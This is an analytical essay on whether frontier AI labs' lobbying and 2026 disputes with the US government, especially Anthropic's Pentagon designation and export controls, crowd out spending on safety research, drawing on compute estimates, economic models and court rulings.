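Anthropic almost certainly spends much more on safety than it did in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year, or sixteenfold in two years. If research took a constant share of that spending, safety spending could have stayed flat from mid-2024 to July 2026 only if safety had used 96 percent of research computing power at the start. A lab that was also training frontier models could not have devoted that much to safety.

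The same is probably true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI has added monitoring and new outside grants, and Google DeepMind was advertising more safety jobs by 2025. Neither has published an estimate of how much of its computing power goes to safety. Meta published one safety paper in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, which is too few to establish a trend. There is little sign that xAI does any safety research.

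It is unknown whether safety's share of labs' resources has grown or shrunk. Sales made up a larger part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's hiring by early 2026, and the number of safety papers did not rise in 2025 even though both companies were growing fast. Those facts suggest that the share fell, but the new monitoring and the pauses suggest that it rose. Even if the share fell, the total amount of resources for safety could have grown substantially. If safety had taken 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in mid-2024, the drop to 6 percent would still have left safety researchers with about eight times as much computing power.

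## Whether political spending takes resources from safety

Political spending takes resources from safety only if a lab doesn't have enough for both. Suppose a lab is spending $50 million on product research that will earn it $80 million, and $10 million on safety tests that are worth $12 million to it, perhaps because customers trust a tested model more. Officials then become open to persuasion, and $2 million of lobbying would bring in $6 million. If the lab can easily raise another $2 million, it funds all three and safety spending stays the same. If it can't spend more than $60 million in total, it takes the $2 million from the tests, which return $1.20 per dollar, rather than from product research, which returns $1.60.

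Political spending therefore crowds out safety research only if money or staff time is scarce and the lab values the last dollar or hour spent on safety less than the last one spent on anything else. If the last $2 million of product research earned only $1.10 per dollar, and the lab valued safety spending more than that, it would cut product research instead.

Even a lab with large reserves could cut safety research if it thought a law would do the same job better.

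### Money

Anthropic is the only lab where we can compare the two kinds of spending with any confidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than it spent in the whole first half of the year, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

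Anthropic estimates that safety used 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July. To convert that into spending on safety, we need to know how much of its computing bill was for research. The earlier calculation assumed half. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, so research took about 60 percent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's share-offering documents that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of computing costs in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 percent, covered research, free users and the company's own use of its models.

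The table applies the 6 percent to each of these shares and compares the result with the $1.97 million Anthropic reported spending on lobbying in the second quarter.

| Research's share of computing costs | Computing for safety research, per quarter | Multiple of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (assumption) | $300 million | 150 |
| 60% (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | $360 million | 180 |
| 73% (if everything outside paying customers were research) | $440 million | 220 |

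The comparison slightly overstates safety spending relative to lobbying, because Anthropic's computing bill was smaller in the quarter that the lobbying figure covers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $5.6 billion for that quarter. If research took 60 percent of that, safety would have used about $200 million, which is still about 100 times the lobbying spending.

Even with the $20 million gift to Public First Action, Anthropic's known political spending is small compared with its spending on computing for safety. The gift and all the lobbying Anthropic reported from the start of 2024 to June 2026 total about $27 million. If all of that had come out of computing for safety, it would have taken about 8 percent of a single quarter's total, assuming the 60 percent figure for research. Anthropic surely spends more on politics than it has to report, but it would need to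 spend $36 million a quarter, 18 times its reported lobbying, to displace a tenth of that computing.

Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, somewhat below Mowshowitz's figure, and its free cash flow for the first half of 2026 at about $3.45 billion. The reserves would pay for lobbying at the second quarter's rate for more than 15,000 years, so a shortage of money can't explain any cut in its safety work in 2026.

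The same is probably true of OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025. If that held in 2026 and safety got only 1 percent of that half, safety would still have used about $60 million of computing a quarter, or 50 times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying.

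Even at a lab that can afford both, a larger policy team might leave less money for a safety team if leaders set one budget for everything that serves the lab's public mission. No lab publishes its budgets in enough detail to check whether this happens.

Money could also become scarce later. Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Tully finds that seven large contracts total $630 billion, and that Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the chips. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs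 jumped in the third quarter*).

If many customers left, Anthropic's managers would have to cut the costs they can control, including salaries, research grants and lobbying. Its policy and safety teams would then compete for money, which they don't do now. But the company would also have chips its customers no longer used, so its safety researchers might have more computing power despite having fewer colleagues. Such a shortage of money does not seem imminent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

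### People and attention

A lab cannot buy more hours for the few people whose judgment it most relies on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic account of how such people divide their effort. It covers workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, which tests measure badly.

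In a simple version, a senior researcher chooses how much effort to give to safety, *a*, and to officials, *b*. Each unit of effort brings a reward, *w* for safety and *v* for politics, and the total effort costs the researcher

½*a*² + ½*b*² + *kab*.

The number *k* measures how far the two tasks compete. If it is positive, time with officials makes safety work more tiring or harder to fit in. If it is negative, each task makes the other easier. The researcher's best choice of safety effort is

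*a* = (*w* − *kv*) / (1 − *k*²).

The table shows what happens when the reward for political work, *v*, rises from 1 to 1.5 while the reward for safety, *w*, stays at 1.

| How the tasks interact | Safety effort | Political effort |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | Falls from 0.67 to 0.33 | Rises from 0.67 to 1.33 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | Stays at 1 | Rises from 1 to 1.5 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | Rises from 2 to 2.33 | Rises from 2 to 2.67 |

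When the tasks compete, a lab could restore the original safety effort by raising the reward for safety from 1 to 1.25. But this only works if the lab can tell good safety work from bad, which is often hard because an accident that a careful researcher prevented is much less visible to the company than officials lifting a restriction on its best model.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the work an employer can easily measure to one person and the rest to another on a fixed salary. Labs already largely do this by hiring lobbyists. This doesn't work when officials want to question the people who built or tested a model, which seems to be why Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington in June.

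The theory also implies that if rewards draw researchers away from safety, commercial rewards probably draw away more of them than political rewards do. Sales are easier to measure than safety or political influence, and a lobbyist can rarely prove that a meeting changed a decision.

Dealing with officials may delay safety work by more than the hours it takes from executives, because other people wait for their decisions. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order. If that person is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average time a decision takes. Suppose each decision takes a chief executive half a day. At 80 percent busy, the average wait is two days. If dealing with officials raises that to 90 percent, the average wait becomes four and a half days for all decisions, including those about safety.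 An executive can avoid this delay by putting urgent safety questions first or letting someone else decide them.

There is very little evidence on how much time labs lose this way. Labs don't publish executives' calendars, and a researcher can spend almost a day a week lobbying without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist. The known cases are single trips, such as the one in June and the flights to the cancelled ceremony in May. No public record appears to show a lab moving a substantial number of safety researchers into government work. If Epoch AI's archive of job postings showed labs starting to advertise policy jobs that require experience in testing models, that would suggest their researchers had been doing policy work and needed relief.

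Surveys in other industries have found that managers spend a good deal of their time dealing with officials. Managers' attention is limited, so the same work at AI labs could take some of it away from safety, but nobody has measured how much.

### Computing power

Computing power is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough to meet demand, despite record investment. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing.

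Lobbying uses almost no computing power, so safety researchers aren't competing with lobbyists for chips. Anthropic describes its computing power in its share-offering documents as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, so giving more to safety leaves less for other work.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a lab should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers as AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the model, a regulator sets the shares to minimise the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may take only a limited amount of service away from customers and may not delay any milestone by more than 12 months.

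Each use of computing power has diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research slows that research by about 29 percent and makes the 18-month period about four months longer. Half of all safety learning comes from a lab's models in use and needs no dedicated computing power. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore increases safety learning by only about a fifth. Each further cut to the customers' share hurts them more than the one before.

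The table shows some results when customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received over the period.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early on | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52.1% |
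| Capability research pays, at a constant rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Safety research does more good early because the knowledge it produces reduces every later risk. The lab also has fewer chips and weaker models then, so customers lose less when safety research takes some of their share. A plan with twelve stages lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly further, to 51 percent.

Taking a unit of computing power from capability research lowers risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But it also delays the point when that research finishes and frees its chips. If customers could use all those chips at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it would be better to take computing power from them now. If they could use none of the chips, which is the assumption behind the table's last row, the computing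 power should come from capability research.

The answer also depends on how a lab initially divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, slowing it a little should benefit the lab in either case, because the delay is so small. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that it was above that threshold, since at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan acknowledges that research's true share could be below 64 percent, because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use.

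Gan takes the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as a scenario, not an estimate. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the best plan in which customers pay would lower it to about 14 percent, and the conclusions about who should pay would not change.

The model does not include political spending, but it gives a sense of scale. One percent of Anthropic's computing costs is about $100 million a quarter, or 50 times its reported lobbying spending. With research at 60 percent of the company's computing power, safety research used less than 4 percent of the total. Raising that to the 14.8 percent in Gan's plan would cost about $1.1 billion a quarter. Anthropic's reported lobbying spending would cover about a fifth of one percent of that increase.

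In Gan's model, the regulator can enforce any division of computing power and the lab has no aims of its own, so the model describes what would reduce risk, not what a lab would choose. A real lab loses revenue when it takes chips from customers, and it may fall behind other leading labs when it takes them from capability research.

### Safety work that wins access

Political and safety spending may also rise together. Officials who decide whether a model is safe to release need to know what it can do, and the lab that built it usually knows most. A lab with good test results can give officials useful information, and one that has found and fixed a serious problem has a reason to ask for a meeting. The last row of the effort table shows this case, in which a higher reward for political work also increases safety effort.

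The return of Anthropic's Fable model with new guardrails fits this idea, and so does the Accord. But both cases show only that officials asked for safety work, not that better safety work gets a lab better treatment. Stronger evidence would be officials giving quicker or more generous decisions to the labs with the strongest safeguards. Nobody can test this yet, because there have been so few decisions and the criteria are secret.

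A lab can also lose research time even as its safety staff grows. Suppose it hires 20 engineers to prepare evidence for the government, and the head of its evaluation team spends a day a week presenting that evidence. The safety budget goes up, but the person best able to design new tests has a fifth less time to do it.

Access probably changes the kind of safety work labs do as well as the amount. The government's classified tests cover cyberattacks but not whether a model deceives its developers. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that labs will shift effort towards what the tests measure.

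For example, a lab might have a safety team of 100 people, half working on cyberattacks and half on deception. If it hires 20 more people to work on cyberattacks and moves 15 across from deception, the team grows by a fifth but has 30 percent fewer people working on deception. A count of safety staff would show only the growth. This may be the right decision if cyberattacks are the more urgent danger, and officials with access to intelligence may be better able than the lab to judge that. The loss is worst when the danger that loses staff is serious but hard to test for, since neither officials nor the lab's managers can easily reward work on it.

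Evaluations win access only if officials believe them. Mills reports distrust of independent evaluators because some have close ties to the industry and many share its investors and funders. It has also become harder to see how models reach their answers, which makes tests harder to interpret. Labs might respond by paying for stricter outside testing, because a result that officials doubt is little help in a negotiation. That would raise safety spending. Labs might instead decide that it is safer to spend the money on a good relationship with an official than on a test the official may not trust, which would support the crowding-out claim.

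### Competition between labs

Labs might spend too little on safety even if they never spoke to a government. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) provides the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

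The teams' choices depend on how much they would mind a rival's success, which the model calls enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ / (*ne*),

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, the reasoning is simple. The second team drops all its precautions to catch up, and the leader can then afford only as much safety as its lead allows.

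The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and the leader's advantage is usually smaller. The race is also more dangerous when teams know more. If five teams know nothing about each other's skill, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 would double the level of safety and lower the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent.

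In this model, taking more precautions slows a team down, and money plays no part. A team that saved $2 million on lobbying would choose the same precautions. Government decisions could still affect safety by changing the size of the lead. Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead and officials delay only its model, cutting the lead to 0.2. With *e* at 1, the team's level of safety falls by a third, although it has spent nothing on politics. A delay that applied equally to every team would leave the lead unchanged.

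In more recent models, labs decide how to divide their resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that choose between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

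*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reaches a similar result about prices. When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing power increases safety only if an equal rise in spending on safety and performance would improve safety more. The crowding-out claim rests on an unstated assumption that money a lab does not spend on politics would make its AI safer. Both models count against this assumption, because the lab might spend the money on speed instead.

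Labs' statements fit the competitive explanation fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills reports that this puts pressure on them to keep releasing better models. Both also have to keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-offering documents to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI research. He also takes them to mean that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

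Yet a month after Anthropic filed those documents, Dario Amodei announced the six-week training delay without waiting for the rest of the industry, and OpenAI paused too. The race model is too simple to explain this because it assumes that one team wins everything and that customers, courts and employees don't punish carelessness. A lab that expects to lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident has a commercial reason to be careful, even in a close race.

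Competition still explains more than political spending can. It affects decisions about computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, while reported lobbying costs a few million. Political work could make a noticeable difference mainly by taking up executives' and senior researchers' time, which would add to the effect of competition.

Political effort could also ease the race between labs. If lobbying leads to a common rule that slows every lab equally, each can take more precautions without falling behind. That may improve safety far more than the staff time spent on lobbying would have if it had gone to safety work.

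When officials single out one lab, crowding out should reduce safety work at that lab, starting with projects that depend on the people who deal with the government, and leave its rivals' safety work unchanged. Stronger competition should instead put pressure on safety at all the leading labs, including those whose executives weren't dealing with the government.

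## Anthropic's disputes with the US government as a test

In 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department put export controls on its two most advanced models. No other American lab faced measures as severe, so Anthropic's record is the closest thing to an experiment on whether unpredictable regulation crowds out spending on safety research.

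### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon began on good terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this history, most of which neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The next month, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner.

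Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given the harm a mistake might cause. Anthropic also worried that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

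Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

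Trump posted his order to federal agencies the following afternoon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, had questioned Claude's use in one, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Having to do this during an operation would be a real problem for a military, whatever the merits of the limits.

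Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The 2018 law is much broader because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic sued on 9 March to challenge his use of both.

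| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continues |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Declines to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

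In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. Lin added that the Pentagon could still buy AI from another company.

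The appeals court saw the same events as an ordinary failure to agree on terms. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He found ample support for the Pentagon's security concern. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

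In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital system. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November.

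For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Customers could not have known in February that the measures would shrink this much. Hegseth's post had forbidden all business with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

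### The export controls

Around 12 June, while the Pentagon litigation was under way, the Commerce Department required an export licence for Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5, the more capable system underlying it. Anthropic shut both down almost overnight. The government cited national security but published no standard that the models had failed.

The department dropped the requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

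Commerce and the Pentagon therefore pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. The Pentagon penalised it for keeping two safety limits, while Commerce made more security work a condition of selling its models. In June, a lab could not have pleased the government just by caring less about safety.

### Raising the price of a safety commitment

The Pentagon dispute suggests that officials' discretion can harm safety without crowding out research spending. Officials can penalise a lab for a safety commitment, which makes the commitment harder to keep even if the lab never hires a lobbyist.

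The expected cost of a commitment includes the added probability of a penalty multiplied by the size of that penalty. If the Pentagon could only have taken its business elsewhere, Anthropic's two limits would have put at most $200 million of revenue from that agreement at risk. But Anthropic told the court that the measures Trump and Hegseth announced could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If a commitment makes a $3 billion penalty 20 percentage points more likely, it adds $600 million to the lab's expected costs, three times the value of the agreement.

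Political spending can protect safety in this situation. If $10 million of lobbying would lower the added chance of the penalty from 20 percentage points to 15, it would cut the lab's expected loss by $150 million. The commitment would then cost less to keep, so the lab might keep a limit it would otherwise have dropped.

The courts disagree about why the government penalized Anthropic, and the reason determines which commitments become riskier for labs. On Lin's account, the government penalized the company for arguing in public, so a lab could have kept the same limits quietly at less risk. On the appeals court's account, the government penalized it for refusing the contract term, and the restrictions trained into Claude counted against it as well. The second reading is worse for safety research, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a large part of what safety teams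 do. But the appeals court was judging what the Pentagon may buy, so a lab that sells little to the military could ignore the ruling.

In its October share-offering document, Anthropic warns investors of dangers beyond the Pentagon. Its positions on safety, it says, could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reports. The company says officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it but not its rivals, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also mentions an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a possible return of the export controls.

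Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's list at about 94 pages. The warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely such a penalty is, but better evidence that Anthropic's management sees a link between the company's safety positions and how officials treat it. Most of the warning's examples had already happened in some form.

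Anthropic has so far accepted the heavier consequences of keeping both limits, and it says it expects to continue supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Its choice may not show how other labs would act, because Anthropic markets itself on safety and might have lost staff and customers by giving in. A lab with less to lose by giving in could decide never to adopt such a limit, and no outsider would notice.

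This kind of loss would also not show up in a count of safety spending. The two limits are contract clauses that take almost no staff or computing power to keep, and dropping them would not have changed Anthropic's safety budget.

### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

Anthropic reported spending $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later. That increase is consistent with the claim, but spending had already reached $1.01 million by the third quarter of 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon began. The dispute therefore can't have caused that earlier rise, which was more than half of the year's increase.

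Comparing Anthropic with labs that officials did not target removes the effect of industry-wide changes. The table makes this comparison for lobbying and for the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers, which are almost the only measures available for several labs over the relevant months.

| Measure | Anthropic | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, last quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | $840,000 to $1.56 million | OpenAI: $890,000 to $1.02 million |
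| Safety papers a month, 2025 to January–May 2026 | 1.7 to 1.6 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together: 1.6 to 3.0 |

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by $590,000 more than OpenAI's in the quarter of the Pentagon dispute, but a difference of about this size can arise for other reasons. In the second quarter of 2025, during the fight in Congress over state AI laws, its spending rose by $500,000 more than OpenAI's, although no agency had singled out Anthropic.

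Anthropic's output of papers was flat while the other labs' nearly doubled, as one would expect from crowding out. But the counts are tiny. If papers appear at random, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even with no real change in the labs' relative output. Research also takes months, so work on most of the papers Anthropic published by May must have begun before Hegseth's ultimatum. And the dispute can hardly explain why Anthropic's rivals published more.

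The rest of Anthropic's record over these months is mixed. In February it dropped its implied promise to pause, but in April it kept Mythos from general release, and in November it delayed training its next model. There is no earlier figure to compare with its July estimate of the share of computing power that goes to safety. None of this suggests that Anthropic's safety work had collapsed, though this evidence would not reveal a loss of 5 or 10 percent.

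The other labs are also an imperfect comparison. OpenAI was under pressure too, since it had to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. It also announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and some customers who left Anthropic presumably went to its competitors. Amodei, who as Anthropic's CEO was not a neutral judge, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

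The government's actions may also have alarmed other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members worried about similar treatment, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty. If rivals responded by lobbying more or promising less, comparing Anthropic with them would understate the total effect of the government's actions.

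Finally, officials penalized Anthropic because it had unusual safety limits and defended them in public. A lab like that might have acted differently from its rivals in 2026 even if the Pentagon had accepted its terms.

### What a proper test would need

A better test would follow several labs over many quarters and ask whether safety spending falls at a lab when its exposure to discretionary decisions rises. The usual model is

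*Sᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *λₜ* + *βDᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*.

*Sᵢₜ* is the logarithm of lab *i*'s safety spending in quarter *t*, and *Dᵢₜ* is its exposure. The lab effect, *αᵢ*, absorbs lasting differences between labs, such as Anthropic consistently spending more on safety than xAI. The quarter effect, *λₜ*, absorbs anything that affects every lab at once, such as a new federal law or a rise in the price of chips. The coefficient *β* measures how safety spending changes with exposure, and *εᵢₜ* is noise.

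The researcher would then run the same model with political spending in place of *S*. If crowding out occurs, *β* should be positive for political spending and negative for safety spending. Finding both would not prove crowding out, because a direct penalty on safety commitments, or a lab's decision to postpone safety work until the rules were clear, could produce the same results. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would need to know whether safety work fell most in teams whose members had to deal with officials.

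Exposure is hard to measure fairly because counting the decisions officials made about each lab would bring back the problem of how they chose their target. One solution is to multiply the share of each lab's revenue that came from the government and its contractors before the disputes by the number of discretionary decisions across the industry in each quarter. In a quarter with five such decisions, a lab with a 10 percent share would score 0.5 and a lab with a 2 percent share would score 0.1, regardless of how either had behaved. A second measure would have to cover decisions about releasing models, which can hurt a lab that sells nothing to the government.

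The lobbying figures are quarterly, but no lab publishes its safety spending that way.

### Why six labs are too few

Complete data for six labs (the five in the institute's paper count, plus Microsoft) over 12 quarters would give 72 observations. But if officials target only one lab, researchers effectively have only one case to learn from.

If targeting had no effect, the one targeted lab out of six would still have a one in six chance, or about 17 percent, of showing the largest fall in safety spending. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5 percent, so even the most striking result possible would fall short of their standard. More quarters of data would not change this. If two of the six labs were targeted, the chance that they would show the two largest falls by luck would be one in 15. With three targeted labs, the equivalent chance would be one in 20.

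More elaborate statistical methods can get around the limit only by making assumptions about random variation in spending. Suppose each lab's safety spending varies randomly by about 20 percent from quarter to quarter, and officials target one lab after the eighth quarter. The effect on that lab's spending would have to be about 38 percent to have an 80 percent chance of being detected by the usual standard of statistical significance. If 70 percent of each random change carried over into the next quarter, as might happen when a lab hires a team, the effect would have to be about 55 percent.

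Crowding out through money would be far smaller than that. Anthropic's reported lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 was roughly 1 percent of its estimated spending on computing power for safety research. Even if every lobbying dollar came out of that spending, it would fall by only about 1 percent. Detecting a fall that small would take about 4,700 labs, half of them targeted, assuming no carry-over in the noise. Losing senior people's time might do more damage. If it cut safety work by 10 percent, about 47 labs would be enough to detect the fall, still many more than exist at the frontier.

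Advancing capabilities create a different problem, which studying more labs would not necessarily solve. A more powerful model needs more safety work and also attracts more attention from officials, so safety and political spending rise together. Suppose a new model leads a lab to spend $40 million more on safety and $2 million more on politics. Officials' discretionary decisions then lead the lab to move $3 million from safety to politics. An outsider would see safety spending rise by $37 million and political spending by $5 million, and might conclude that each political dollar brings $7.40 of safety work, even though $3 million of the political spending was taken from safety.

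This seems to have happened with Mythos. Because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, Anthropic limited its release, put resources into securing critical software and briefed senior officials in several agencies, all in the same spring. Quarter effects cannot correct for this, because only one lab made the advance. A researcher could control for the test scores of each lab's systems, but the strongest systems are often secret, and officials may react to them before the public knows they exist.

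The dates of court rulings partly avoid this problem, because judges do not time them to fit a lab's progress. The injunction of 26 March reduced Anthropic's exposure, and the ruling of 25 September increased it. If the dispute was taking up safety researchers' time, they should have had more time for research in April and less in October. However, the company had months to prepare for the possibility of the September ruling. Two of the three judges had sounded sympathetic to the government in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

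Anthropic may have the most informative data. The export controls lasted about 18 days, came with little warning and drew senior technical staff to Washington. The company could compare the calendars, experiments and test results of teams that lost people in those weeks with those of similar teams that did not. The comparison would cover only one lab and one emergency, but it would measure displaced safety work directly, and Anthropic could publish the results without revealing anything about its models.

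## Whether fixed rules leave more for safety

A lab whose obligations are set out in a statute has less reason to send engineers to Washington to lobby, but it may not use the time it saves for safety. Fixed rules leave more for safety only if they require safety work or make it profitable. The classic economic argument for rules is about this effect on incentives, and it applies even when nobody lobbies.

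### Why a well-meaning official may need a rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule, even if it understands its policies' effects and wants the best result for society. This happens because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

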